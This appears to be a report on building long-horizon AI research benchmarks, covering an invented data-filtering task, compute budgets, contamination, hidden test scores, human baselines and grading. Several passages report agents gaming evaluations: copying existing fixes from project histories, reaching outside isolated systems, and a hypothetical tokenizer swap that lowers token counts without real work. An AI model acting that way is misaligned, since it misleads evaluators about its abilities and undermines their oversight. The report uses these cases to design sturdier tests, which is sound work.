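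The environment might change partway through a project, as when new data arrives or a colleague alters shared code. For a fair comparison, every participant should meet the change at the same stage of the work. Introducing it after a fixed number of hours doesn't ensure this, because an agent may finish in 19 hours what takes a person 60. The evaluators could introduce it when a participant reaches a milestone, such as the end of the fifth training run, but then they have to write and test a version of the change for every route a participant might take.

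For a first set of week-long AI research tasks, limits on computing power are the best value because they cost little to add and real researchers face them every day. Human grading is expensive but hard to avoid when a question has no fixed measure of success. Evaluators can add other agents and a changing environment later, unless they want to know how an agent would work within a team.

### An invented problem: the same model from less text

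In an invented example, a participant has ten working days and eight GPUs to find a data-filtering method, a rule for discarding part of the training text, that lets a small language model reach a set loss on fewer training tokens. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The model needs 20 billion tokens of unfiltered web text to reach the set loss, but an unpublished filtering method cuts this by 30%, to 14 billion. The evaluators do not tell the participant about the method or the size of the reduction, because a researcher would not normally know that such a large reduction was possible.

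The measure is fixed, and a program can compute it by counting tokens. The evaluators know that a good method exists, but it is hidden, so participants can't look it up. The 30% is a reference point rather than a maximum, since someone may find a better method.

A run on 20 billion tokens occupies all eight GPUs for about ten hours, so the participant can do at most about 24 such runs in ten days. Tests on a much smaller model take minutes, but a filter that helps the smaller model may not help the larger one. The participant must decide how much evidence from small tests justifies a ten-hour run. If the results of that run are disappointing, the filter may have been too strict, or the whole idea may have been wrong.

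A manager could still split the search into half-day pieces by giving ten people one published filter each to try. This matters more the better those filters are. In the example, the best published filter saves 12%, so a participant who works through the literature gets less than halfway to 30%. If it saved 29%, the same ten days would mostly test patience. The evaluators therefore have to run the published filters themselves before they accept the problem.

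A badly chosen overnight run also uses only about 4% of the computing time, so the penalty for a mistake is mild. The example has none of the other features on METR's list. Because the participant receives both the question and the measure, success would show that an agent can find a method but would be little evidence that it can find a question worth asking.

Ten days is the time limit, but the evaluators won't know how long the task takes a person until people have attempted it. A good researcher might need three days or thirty. The evaluators also need the inventors of the method to delay publishing it for as long as the task is in use. Once it is published, a new model's training data may include the method, and a 30% saving could come from memorization.

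## Building the environment, setting budgets and testing the task

After choosing a problem, evaluators have to turn it into a task that a person or an agent can attempt without further help. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds each of its 36 research and engineering tasks from five parts: an instruction, an environment, a verifier, a reference solution and a time budget. The environment is an isolated computer system with the files and software for the task. The verifier is the program that grades the result, and the reference solution is a human-written answer that the agent never sees.

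### Instructions and starting materials

The instructions must state the goal, the measure, the limits and what to submit. In the invented data-filtering example, the participant gets a pool of 100 billion tokens of web text and must submit a program that selects part of it. The evaluators then train the small language model on the selection and count the tokens it needs to reach the target loss.

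That description still has gaps. A very strict filter may leave so little text that the model trains on the same pages twice. The instructions must therefore say that every token counts each time the model reads it. They must also say whether the filter may use a language model and how long it may run. If the grading program stops any filter after six hours and the instructions do not mention this, a good researcher could lose two weeks' work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) used a language model to compare each task's instructions with its grading program and check that the instructions contained everything needed to pass without giving away hidden answers.

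*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) provides a simple template for the files. In each of its seven short machine learning tasks, the agent gets the data, a locked script for preparing data and evaluating models, and a basic training script that it may improve on. The agent cannot install software, and the final scoring happens outside its workspace. In the invented example, the evaluators would lock the language model and its training code and let the participant change only the filter.

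A starting solution saves participants days of set-up, but it can also influence their ideas. *ResearchGym* reports that more than 20 agent runs on one task all followed the same basic recipe, and suggests that the supplied code often causes such convergence. The evaluators in the example supply several published filters of different kinds, including the best one, so that no single filter looks like the expected starting point.

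The ResearchGym team removed the new method from each paper's code, then put it back to confirm that the code reproduced the paper's scores. They then checked by hand that the starting code ran and contained no hint of the missing method. If the method were a filter, for example, a leftover setting named after it would reveal the method.

### Budgets for time, computing power and model use

If the budget is too small, a failure may show only that the agent ran out of resources. Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks limit spending on the model to about $1 to $10, even when the task would take a person weeks. One run on its MirrorCode benchmark cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. For the benchmark's current leaderboard, Epoch AI allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt.

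A bigger budget does not help every agent. The ResearchGym team gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, and most of those runs did not improve. Newer agents have made better use of long runs. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gives agents 24 hours for each of 29 open-ended machine learning tasks, and on average the agents kept improving throughout. GPT-6 Astra led for about the first three hours, and then Claude Fable 5.1 overtook it.

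Agents also misjudge how much time they have. On the AutoLab tasks, some stopped early and others used the whole budget without submitting anything. The scaffold should show the time, computing power and money that remain, and the instructions should specify which version counts if time runs out. The scaffold affects spending too. Xu and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 cost $0.40 per attempt and scored 0.21 on average in one scaffold, but cost $2.05 and scored 0.64 in another, where they had told it to keep optimising.

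### Equal time or equal money

Evaluators comparing agents with people have to decide which resources to give both in equal amounts. Equal working hours would be unfair to the agent in the example. A person works 80 hours over ten days, but the GPUs also run at night, so there is time for 24 full-length training runs. An agent with 80 hours of running time could fit in only eight.

If the agent and the person get the same budget in money, the agent can spend more of it on GPUs. Suppose, for illustration, that the person costs $100 an hour and each GPU costs $3 an hour. An attempt that takes the person 80 hours and 1,920 GPU-hours then costs $8,000 in labour and $5,760 in computing, or $13,760 in total. If an agent needs only $1,500 of model use, it has $12,260 left for GPUs, more than twice what the person spent on them.

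| What the person and the agent have in equal amounts | What the agent gets | Full-length training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 80 hours on 8 GPUs | 8 |
| Calendar time and GPUs | 240 hours on 8 GPUs | 24 |
| Total cost | $13,760, enough for 17 GPUs for 240 hours | 51 |

Equal cost is the right rule for a company that wants to know whether an agent would be cheaper than a researcher. It tests research judgment poorly here, because an agent with 51 runs has less need to choose among experiments. Prices also change, so the same agent could get a different budget six months later.

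The evaluators in the example should give the agent and the person ten days and eight GPUs each, and cap the agent's model use at $8,000, the cost of the person's labour. The agent can still read results overnight and start the next run immediately. There is no reason to remove this advantage, because the agent would also have it in a real research team.

Agents given equal time can still spend very different amounts of money. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on the AutoLab tasks with the same time limits. Claude Opus 4.7 cost an average of $89.90 per task and GPT-5.5 cost $16.50, but their average best scores in three attempts were close, at 0.790 and 0.772. Evaluators should therefore publish the cost of each attempt next to its score.

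### Keeping the answer out of training data and search results

Even a small leak can raise scores substantially. Bespoke Labs condensed what agents had learned in long runs into one sentence and gave it as a hint to agents limited to 200 steps. Across 22 tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.441 on the hidden tests without the hint and 0.547 with it. Its full-length runs averaged 0.592, so the hint produced about 70% of the gain that came from running longer. A hint is less useful to an agent that cannot carry it out. The GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym got the core idea of the hidden method on some runs, and on two tasks it built a working version that still scored below the supplied baselines.

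Researchers normally have internet access, so removing it makes a task less realistic. ResearchGym allowed web search but limited it to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses related to the papers. A blocklist covers only the pages the evaluators know about.

Agents can easily find existing answers to the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which are taken from the change histories of software projects. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted internet access.

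For the data-filtering task, a local library is safer than a filtered search engine. The evaluators copy the relevant papers and software manuals onto the test system and disconnect it from the internet. For a fair comparison with the agents, people must use the same library. Agents under test reached outside systems several times in 2026, so evaluators must verify the isolation by trying to break it.

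Disconnecting the system does not stop a model from using answers it learned in training. Epoch AI keeps three of MirrorCode's 25 programs private and screens models for signs that they have memorized the public ones. Agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed on others that showed signs of memorization. Memorization therefore does not seem to explain most of the results, although Epoch AI cannot rule out that it helped.

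The hidden filter in the example is unpublished, but a model may still be able to name it without doing the research. Before release, the evaluators can give each model no tools and ask it to suggest 50 ways of filtering the text. If the hidden filter is on the list, the model has either seen it or can think of it in a minute, so finding it is not two weeks' work. The evaluators also send the task to a company's servers every time they test its model, so they need the company to agree not to train on it.

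### Validation scores and hidden test scores

A participant who checks a score often enough can raise it without improving the method. Suppose 20 filters are equally good, and chance shifts the measured saving of each with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The filter with the highest score will look about 1.9 points better than it is. With 100 filters, the difference grows to 2.5 points.

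Bespoke Labs deals with this by scoring each task on two sets of data. The agent may submit any number of times, and after each submission it receives a validation score and the time remaining. Whenever a submission beats the best validation score so far, the system also grades it on sealed test data in a separate container. The agent never sees the test score, so it cannot use that score to choose what to try next.

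To see how much of the progress carries over, Bespoke Labs compares the average validation result *V* with the average test result *T*:

gap = (V − T) / max(|V|, |T|)

If *V* is 0.60 and *T* is 0.54, the gap is 10%. Bespoke Labs cautions that a gap does not prove that the agent tuned its work to the validation data, because the test data may be harder. Models that submitted more often had slightly lower test results on average, with a weak correlation of −0.26.

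The benchmark's main measure is the test score averaged over the whole run. If the agent holds the test score *r*ᵢ for a time Δ*t*ᵢ in a run of length *L*, the result is

AUARC = Σ rᵢ Δtᵢ / L

An agent that scores 0.2 for six hours and 0.5 for the next 18 has a time-averaged score of 0.425. One that scores 0.2 for 18 hours and 0.6 for the last six averages only 0.3, despite its better final solution. Averaging over time is useful for comparing how fast agents improve. In a two-week research task, where nobody uses the filter until the end, the final test score matters more.

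Four of the seven 1GC-7RC tasks compute the final score on validation data rather than separate test data, so an agent can raise its score by tuning to the validation data.

For the data-filtering task, the evaluators need two collections of text outside the training pool, one for validation and one for the test. The test text should come from different websites than the validation text. If both came from a random split of the same web pages, a filter could do well on the test by learning to keep pages from the validation websites. The evaluators also have to remove copies of the test text from the pool, or the model could reach the set loss partly by memorizing it. They calculate the test score once, on the final submission.

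### Runs that outlast a model's context

A ten-day run produces far more text than a model can process at once. Epoch AI's scaffold uses compaction, which condenses earlier parts of the run to make room for new text. AutoResearchExam's scaffold turns the conversation so far into a handover summary before each new experiment. Li and colleagues also told their agents to save their work after every round and keep a journal of experiments.

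They found that such records usually improve the next attempt but can also preserve mistakes. If one unlucky run leads the agent in the example to write that removing repetitive pages does not help, later summaries may repeat this as fact. The agent should therefore be able to reopen the original logs and check.

The environment also has to save training state regularly, so that a hardware failure on the sixth day does not end the attempt. Evaluators should decide in advance how much lost time they will restore, and apply the same rule to human participants. They should also watch a full ten-hour run to confirm that its log keeps updating. In one ResearchGym trial, an agent started three training runs in the background, saw only empty logs and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

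### What unchecked tasks cost

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which had become "increasingly contaminated". OpenAI withdrew the recommendation that July. By then, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

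OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a coding benchmark are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each one under a researcher's supervision, and five experienced software engineers reviewed it separately. The supervised agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. Some instructions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour.

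These defects can raise or lower scores. If the broken 30% of tasks were all impossible, no model could score above 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were lenient or because it reproduced the original solution. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

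The same defect rate would lose much more time in long tasks. In a suite of 20 tasks of 80 hours each, six would be broken, and one human attempt at each broken task would waste 480 working hours in total.

### Checks before release

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound task. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The grading program should pass the agent if and only if it has completed the task, and establishing both conditions takes more than one check.

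The evaluators run the reference solution, a hidden filter, through the complete grading process and confirm that the model reaches the set loss after about 14 billion tokens. This shows that at least one solution works, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that the test may not cover the methods an agent would use. For example, if the hidden filter uses simple word rules, it will pass on a grading machine without a free GPU, while an equally good filter that uses a small language model will crash.

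The evaluators should submit the starting filter unchanged. It keeps everything, so the saving should be zero. They should also submit a filter that discards everything, because a badly written grading program might record that the model used no tokens and report a saving of 100%. Submitting the best published filter should give a saving of 12%, which participants have to beat to show any progress of their own.

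The next step is to measure random variation, because two training runs on the same text give slightly different results. Suppose five runs with the hidden filter need 13.7, 13.9, 14.0, 14.1 and 14.3 billion tokens. The standard deviation is 0.22 billion, or 1.1 percentage points of saving. Two filters whose single-run scores differ by less than about three points could then be equally good. Training on each final submission three times and averaging the results would reduce that margin to about 1.8 points.

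**Trial runs.** *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) had two people independently complete each task, but the median task took only about 1.6 hours. Two complete attempts at the data-filtering task would take 160 hours. It takes less time to have one person attempt the whole task and a second work on it for two days, which is long enough to find most of the unclear instructions. Agents can make more attempts at lower cost. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) used pilot runs to find shortcuts and then removed them.

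Evaluators have to read the records of failed trials, because a score of zero does not show what went wrong. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that no agent had passed honestly. Only 78 were possible evidence of a limit on the agents' ability. The reference solution failed on 14 tasks, technical faults caused at least half of the failures on eight, and four could be passed only by cheating the grading program. For the other 21, the records did not establish that a solution was possible. On one task, all 18 attempts ended in technical faults before the agent did any substantial work. Even among the 78, only 25 had more than one recorded run of the reference solution.

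Xu and colleagues told an agent to look for ways to score well without doing the work, then repaired or removed every task where it succeeded. In the example, such an agent might replace the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with one that produces longer tokens. This would lower the token count without improving the choice of text. The agent might also make its filter output text that is not in the pool. The evaluators can prevent both by locking the tokenizer and comparing every selected page with the original.

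The order of the checks affects how much staff time they take. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026) runs automated checks first, so that human reviewers see only the tasks that pass. In the example, the five runs with the hidden filter take 35 hours on the eight GPUs and hardly any staff time. The person's full attempt should come last, after the agents have searched for shortcuts, because a flaw found on the ninth day would waste most of two weeks' work. If the evaluators change the grading program after the person's attempt, they have to repeat the reference and do-nothing runs and regrade the submission.

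## Measuring how people do: time, cost and the junior-researcher baseline

If only one person has worked through a finished task, evaluators know that the task works but not how long it usually takes, because people's times vary so much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that an error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift AI models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would make a 60-hour task look like a 26-hour or a 138-hour one. A human baseline therefore needs several people, and a junior-researcher baseline also needs a definition of "junior" that another team could apply.

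### Who counts as a junior researcher

Few of the experienced professionals METR has timed would qualify as junior researchers. Kwa and colleagues report that most had also attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A junior researcher may be a new hire who has passed several hard interviews at an AI company, or a first-year doctoral student at a university. Limiting years of experience removes some of this ambiguity, but a definition must also specify what participants know about the topic and what AI help they may use.

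Knowledge of the topic can greatly change how long a task takes. In METR's 2025 study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Kwa and colleagues attribute such gaps to context, meaning information that experienced staff use but that is not in the task description or known to most outside experts. For example, a maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs in the same program. A job that takes a maintainer an afternoon could therefore count as a week-long task in a benchmark that times newcomers.

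The study covered only a small set of issues at one organisation, so the range is a rough guide. The success rates of the AI agents of the time matched what METR's curve predicts from the contractors' times and were lower than it predicts from the maintainers' times. An agent with a 60-hour horizon based on newcomers' times may therefore fail at much of what an experienced team member does in 60 hours.

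The rules on AI help have varied even within METR's data. METR threw out some attempts because participants had used prohibited AI tools, but *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR permitted AI help on the RE-Bench tasks. That post calculates horizons for WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems, assuming a typical AI researcher working without AI. People with AI help finish sooner, which shortens both the human time for a task and the horizon of a model that completes it. The human time would also keep changing as the AI tools improved.

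It is defensible either to allow or to forbid AI help for the human participants, but forbidding it is better for defining a task's length. A participant with a strong agent could hand over nearly the whole task, and the evaluators would then be comparing one agent with another. The case for allowing it is that a company that hires a junior researcher in 2026 gets someone who uses AI all day, so it would want to compare the agent with a person who has AI help. Evaluators can add a second group with AI help if they have the money.

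In the invented data-filtering task, the evaluators define a junior researcher as someone with one to three years of full-time research experience who has trained a language model before but has never worked on choosing training text. The participants work without AI. If a second group were allowed to use it, the AI model would have to run on the test system itself, because that system has no internet connection.

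### Recruiting, instructing and paying participants

The evaluators advertise at several universities and companies and give every applicant a paid four-hour test, such as repairing a broken training script. The test screens out people who could not start the task. If it is too hard, it also screens out ordinary junior researchers, so the evaluators should publish the test and the share of applicants who passed. Witkin criticises METR for relying on a very small, biased sample of its peers. Advertising openly and publishing the pass rate would address part of that objection, although a sample of six would still be small.

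Participants get the same written instructions, files and software as the agents. If a participant asks what a rule means, the evaluators send the answer to everyone and add it to the agents' instructions. Participants also sign an agreement not to publish the task or paste it into an online AI service, where it could end up in a model's training data.

Pay affects both effort and speed. METR gave bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other participants. The speed bonus suits a two-hour task with a definite end, but in a two-week search for a better method it would reward people for submitting early. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR has played down its data on how often people succeed because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The post argues that agents' reliability should still be compared with people's, because the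 alternative is to require the same success rate of agents at every task length, even though people fail more often on longer tasks too.

In the invented example, each participant costs $12,000 for 80 hours, or $150 an hour instead of the $100 assumed earlier. The agent's cap on model use, which matches the cost of a person's labour, also rises to $12,000. The evaluators pay each person $10,000 for the hours worked and set aside an average of $2,000 each for a bonus that grows with the number of tokens saved. The bonus gives someone whose first idea fails on the sixth day a reason to try another.

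### Timing two weeks of work

METR recorded participants' screens and sound so that its staff could check for cheating. Over two weeks, recordings also help show when participants were working, but they miss time spent thinking about the problem on a walk. The evaluators in the example ask participants to log all the time they spend on the task, including time away from the computer, and compare the logs with samples of the recordings. Overnight training runs do not count as working hours.

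The ten working days should be consecutive. A participant who spread the 80 hours over two months of evenings could run experiments on far more nights, but would also have to remember each week what the previous week's experiments had shown. If the evaluators can recruit only part-time participants, they should cap each attempt at the same 1,920 GPU-hours.

The system saves each participant's current filter at the end of every day. The evaluators grade these copies later, without telling the participant the scores, to find out when each person reached a given saving. Grading takes 60 training runs for six people, which cost at most $14,400 at $3 per GPU-hour. The evaluators set the target at a 15% saving because the best published filter saves 12%, and chance variation in a single training run is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

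| Participant (invented) | Tokens saved by the final filter | Working hours until a filter saved 15% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | Not reached in 80 |
| B | 8% | Not reached in 80 |
| C | 16% | 64 |
| D | 19% | 40 |
| E | 24% | 48 |
| F | 31% | 24 |

F slightly outdid the hidden method, which saves 30%. A and B would have done better to submit the best published filter, which was among their starting materials. Each had spent the last few days on an idea that worked on the small test model but failed on the larger one. The evaluators should keep both results, because junior researchers make this kind of mistake.

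### The bias from timing only successful attempts

METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts alone. For HCAST, the largest of its original task sets, it kept 286 of about 460 attempts after removing failures and attempts with other problems. It then takes the geometric mean of each task's times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does.

Applied to the four people who reached the target in the example, this method gives a human time of 41 hours. But it leaves out A and B, who worked for 80 hours without reaching the target and so would need more than 80 hours. The median for all six people lies between 48 and 64 hours, at about 56. A shorter deadline makes the bias worse. If the evaluators had stopped everyone after 48 hours, C would have failed too, and the task would have looked shorter, with a mean of 36 hours, because only three people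 had finished it.

The bias makes agents look weaker than they are. If a task takes people 56 hours but the evaluators record 41, an agent that completes it gets credit for only 41. ErnestScribbler estimates that including the failed attempts raises the time horizons of AI models by 28% to 47%. The analysis is a pseudonymous blog post, and AI wrote almost all of its code, but the code is public, so others can check it.

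METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If a participant leaves on the third day for a new job, evaluators know only that the task takes that person more than about 20 hours. Evaluators should therefore record why each attempt ended. They can then use methods from medical statistics to include the 20 hours without treating the person as having failed.

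Evaluators can also use the results by fixing the time and comparing scores, as METR did for RE-Bench. In the example, the average saving of 16.3% becomes the pass mark for an 80-hour task. Only three of the six people whose results set the mark would pass. C would miss by 0.3 percentage points, less than the random variation between training runs. A program can apply this pass mark easily, but the evaluators should publish all six savings, because the average doesn't show that they range from 0 to 31%.

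### PaperBench: 48 hours of work by machine learning PhDs

PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, includes a human baseline longer than a working week. Participants must reproduce the main results of machine learning papers without using the authors' code. OpenAI chose 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and worked with their authors to divide the work into 8,316 requirements, each graded pass or fail. A requirement might be that the code contains a certain step or that a result matches the paper.

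The requirements for each paper form a tree. Every branch has a weight, and its score is the weighted average of the scores *s*ᵢ of the parts below it, where *w*ᵢ are their weights:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a paper's method has a weight of 3 and its results a weight of 2. A participant who completes 80% of the method and 10% of the results scores (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1) / 5, or 52%. Partial credit is useful in long tasks because most attempts would otherwise score zero.

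For the baseline, OpenAI recruited people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. On a subset of three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's model o1. At first, o1 wrote a lot of code quickly and led, but its score rose little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. With an eight-hour baseline, o1 would have appeared to be ahead.

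The AI result is out of date, because o1 dates from 2024, but the human result is still informative. Even the best attempts fell well short of a full reproduction after 48 hours, so nobody knows how long the complete task would take a person. The 41.4% figure is also not what a typical participant achieved. In the data-filtering example, the average saving is 16%, but the best of three people picked at random from the six would save 26% on average. An agent that saves 20% would therefore beat the average participant but not the best of three.

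### Estimated times for most long tasks

Few benchmarks have measured how long their longest tasks take people. When METR added long tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, the share of tasks of eight hours or more with measured human times fell from 43% (6 of 14) to 16% (5 of 31). METR also revised its human time estimates for 26 tasks in that update. For tasks without a successful timed attempt, it estimates the time from similar tasks and from its own staff's test runs, which did not follow the strict rules of a baseline.

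According to Newsroom America, the far longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 also rely on estimates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results of 20 November 2026 and covers difficulty estimation and human baselines together in an appendix. How reliable an estimated length is depends on how many of the estimates the evaluators compared with real attempts, and on how similar the attempted tasks were to the rest.

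Estimates of how long people take have gone wrong on shorter tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took longer, and the annotators underestimated the easiest tasks most. Using the annotators' estimates, METR found that the time horizon of AI models doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time was 104 days for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the faster trend probably comes from the errors in the estimates.

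Errors in the estimates of human time do less harm if they are proportionally the same for tasks of every length. If every estimate is half the true time, all the horizons are half as long as they should be, but the doubling time is unchanged. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of treating the uncertainty in human times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the hard tasks look too short and could change the trend.

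A stable trend does little to help evaluators compare an agent with junior researchers, though. They need to know how well junior researchers do on particular tasks, and they cannot tell from an estimate of 60 hours whether one in six junior researchers would succeed or five in six.

### What measuring everything would cost

Six people working 80 hours each at $150 an hour cost $72,000 per task. If a benchmark has 30 tasks, the labour costs $2.16 million. Computing adds $34,560 per task for the attempts and up to $14,400 per task for grading the daily copies, bringing the total to up to about $3.6 million. This total excludes the cost of building the tasks and of replacing people who drop out.

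The labour comes to 14,400 hours, almost six times the 2,529 hours of human attempts in METR's original study. According to a reply in the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, even the incomplete baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years of work. Recruitment may be as hard as raising the money, because 180 people would each have to take two weeks away from their other work.

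Evaluators could halve the cost of labour, to $1.08 million, by using three people per task instead of six. But in the example, the three might by chance be A, B and C, with an average saving of 8%, or D, E and F, with an average of about 25%. These chance differences partly cancel out over 30 tasks, so three people per task may be enough to estimate how junior researchers do on the whole benchmark, but they are too few to determine the length of any one task reliably.

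### Cheaper substitutes

The cheapest substitute is to ask experts how long a task would take. Having three experts each study a task for two hours costs $900 at the same rate, about 1% of the labour cost of six full attempts. Experts can recognise work that will obviously take longer than a day, but they are less likely to foresee how many plausible ideas will fail, and they may imagine themselves doing the task instead of a newcomer. To limit these errors, evaluators can define "junior researcher" and ask each expert separately for a low, a middle and a high estimate of how long one would take.

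Records of past projects include real dead ends if somebody wrote them down. METR tried to reconstruct the human effort behind the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour.

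METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. The agreement between the two methods is only weak support for it, since neither used records of working hours. The contributors also said they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, so an evaluator who relied only on the contest's public history, which consists of 82 improvements, would miss most of the work. Projects that people abandoned may have left no record, which would create the same bias as timing only successful attempts.

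A research team's records also describe people who already knew the topic. If the inventors of the hidden filter needed 50 hours, a newcomer might need several times as long. OpenAI sorts the tasks its researchers give to agents by estimated hours of human work, and those estimates may also assume someone who knows the project. An eight-hour task at OpenAI may therefore not be comparable to an eight-hour task at METR.

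Timing parts of a task works when the parts have clear boundaries. In the invented 60-hour task about lost accuracy, six people could spend about ten hours each reproducing the drop, and another six could start from the known cause and spend about 20 hours each on the fix. That costs $27,000, half as much as six attempts at the whole task, and people are easier to recruit for one to three days than for a week and a half. But this leaves out the 30-hour search for the cause, where people probably differ most. The second group also has to learn the code from scratch, so its times for the fix will be too long. The data-filtering task consists almost entirely of such a search, so timing its parts would reveal little.

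Results from AI models can help to check estimated human times but cannot replace them, because a task's difficulty for AI models does not show what a junior researcher would achieve on it. Nguyen and Fithian's curve converts human time into difficulty for AI models, so a task far from the curve is much easier or harder for the models than expected from its estimated human time. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks grow to include longer tasks.

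For a benchmark of 30 tasks, a reasonable compromise is to get expert estimates for all of them and full baselines for six. The estimates cost $27,000 and the labour for the baselines $432,000, so the total is about a fifth of the $2.16 million that labour for all 30 baselines would cost. The evaluators should pick the six at random, because results from the tasks that are easiest to staff might not apply to the others.

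Evaluators can then compare the experts' estimates with the measured times. If people took about one and a half times as long as the experts expected on each of the six tasks, evaluators can reasonably lengthen the other 24 estimates by half. If the ratio of measured to estimated time ranged from 0.7 on one task to 4 on another, no single correction would work, and they should publish a wide range for each unmeasured task. Either way, they should compare agents with junior researchers only on the six tasks that junior researchers have attempted.

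## Scoring the work

At the end of the invented data-filtering task, each participant submits a program that selects training text. Evaluators can grade it in four ways. They can report a fixed measure, here the percentage of tokens saved, or set a pass mark on that measure. They can apply a rubric, a list of requirements that people or a language model check one by one. Or they can ask an expert for an overall judgment, which requires participants to submit a report as well. The prices in the table are also invented and assume that experts cost $150 an hour.

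| Method | Cost per submission | How far two gradings agree | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed measure | Up to $720 for three training runs | Usually within 1.8 percentage points | It ignores everything outside the measure |
| Pass mark | The same | Almost always, except near the mark | It treats very different results as equal |
| Rubric | $600 for four hours of an expert's time, or a few dollars for a model | Probably well on facts and less well on quality | It can reward the finished parts of a failed project |
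| Expert's overall judgment | $2,400 for two days | Poorly for middling work | The result depends on which expert does the grading |

### What a number leaves out

A fixed measure is cheap and repeatable, but very different work can get the same score. Li and colleagues compared agents on the AutoLab tasks, where a program scores each submission from 0 to 1 relative to the starting version and an expert's solution. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.652. GPT-5.5 was better at turning its ideas into working code (0.958 against 0.889), while Gemini was better at keeping its best result and recovering from setbacks (0.920 against 0.858). The final score does not show these differences, which someone trying to improve either agent would need to know.

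The score also does not show whether the method is new. In the data-filtering task, an agent that combines two published filters would get the same score as one that discovers a new principle if they saved the same number of tokens. Li and colleagues took the best solution from each of seven models on each of 36 tasks and counted only three of the 252 as novel. Language models did the judging, so the exact number is uncertain.

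Evaluators who want to calculate a time horizon have to turn the measure into success or failure. In the example, the pass mark is the target saving of 15%, so participants A (0%) and B (8%) fail, while C (16%), D (19%), E (24%) and F (31%) pass. A pass or fail result doesn't show that F saved almost twice as much as C, or how far A and B fell short.

Chance can decide the result when a submission is close to the pass mark. Suppose C's filter really saves 16%. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points between training runs, if each evaluator trains the model once, C would fail about 18% of the time and two evaluators would disagree about 30% of the time. If each evaluator averages three runs, C would fail about 6% of the time and the two would disagree about 11% of the time. They would almost never disagree about D, which is four points above the mark.

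The choice of mark can also reverse a ranking. For example, one agent might save 16% on every attempt, while another saves 30% on half its attempts and 10% on the rest. If the mark is 15%, the steady agent passes every time and the erratic one passes half the time. Raising the mark to 20% reduces the steady agent's pass rate to zero and leaves the erratic agent's unchanged. A company that can run several attempts would prefer the erratic agent, because the company can measure the savings and keep the best filter. Evaluators should therefore choose the mark before they see any agent's results and publish the savings next to the pass rate.

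### Code that passes tests but is not ready to use

In software, researchers can directly check whether work that earns a passing score is usable, because people can review the same code that automated tests have scored. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming jobs from two large open-source projects. The jobs had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could accept without changes.

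All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of them, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole task. The estimates were rough and came from people who had not written the original code. Nobody has shown that the same proportion holds for longer tasks, but if it did, the repair for a 60-hour task would take 20 hours.

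That model is long out of date, and the sample was tiny. A larger follow-up by METR (2026) covered five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

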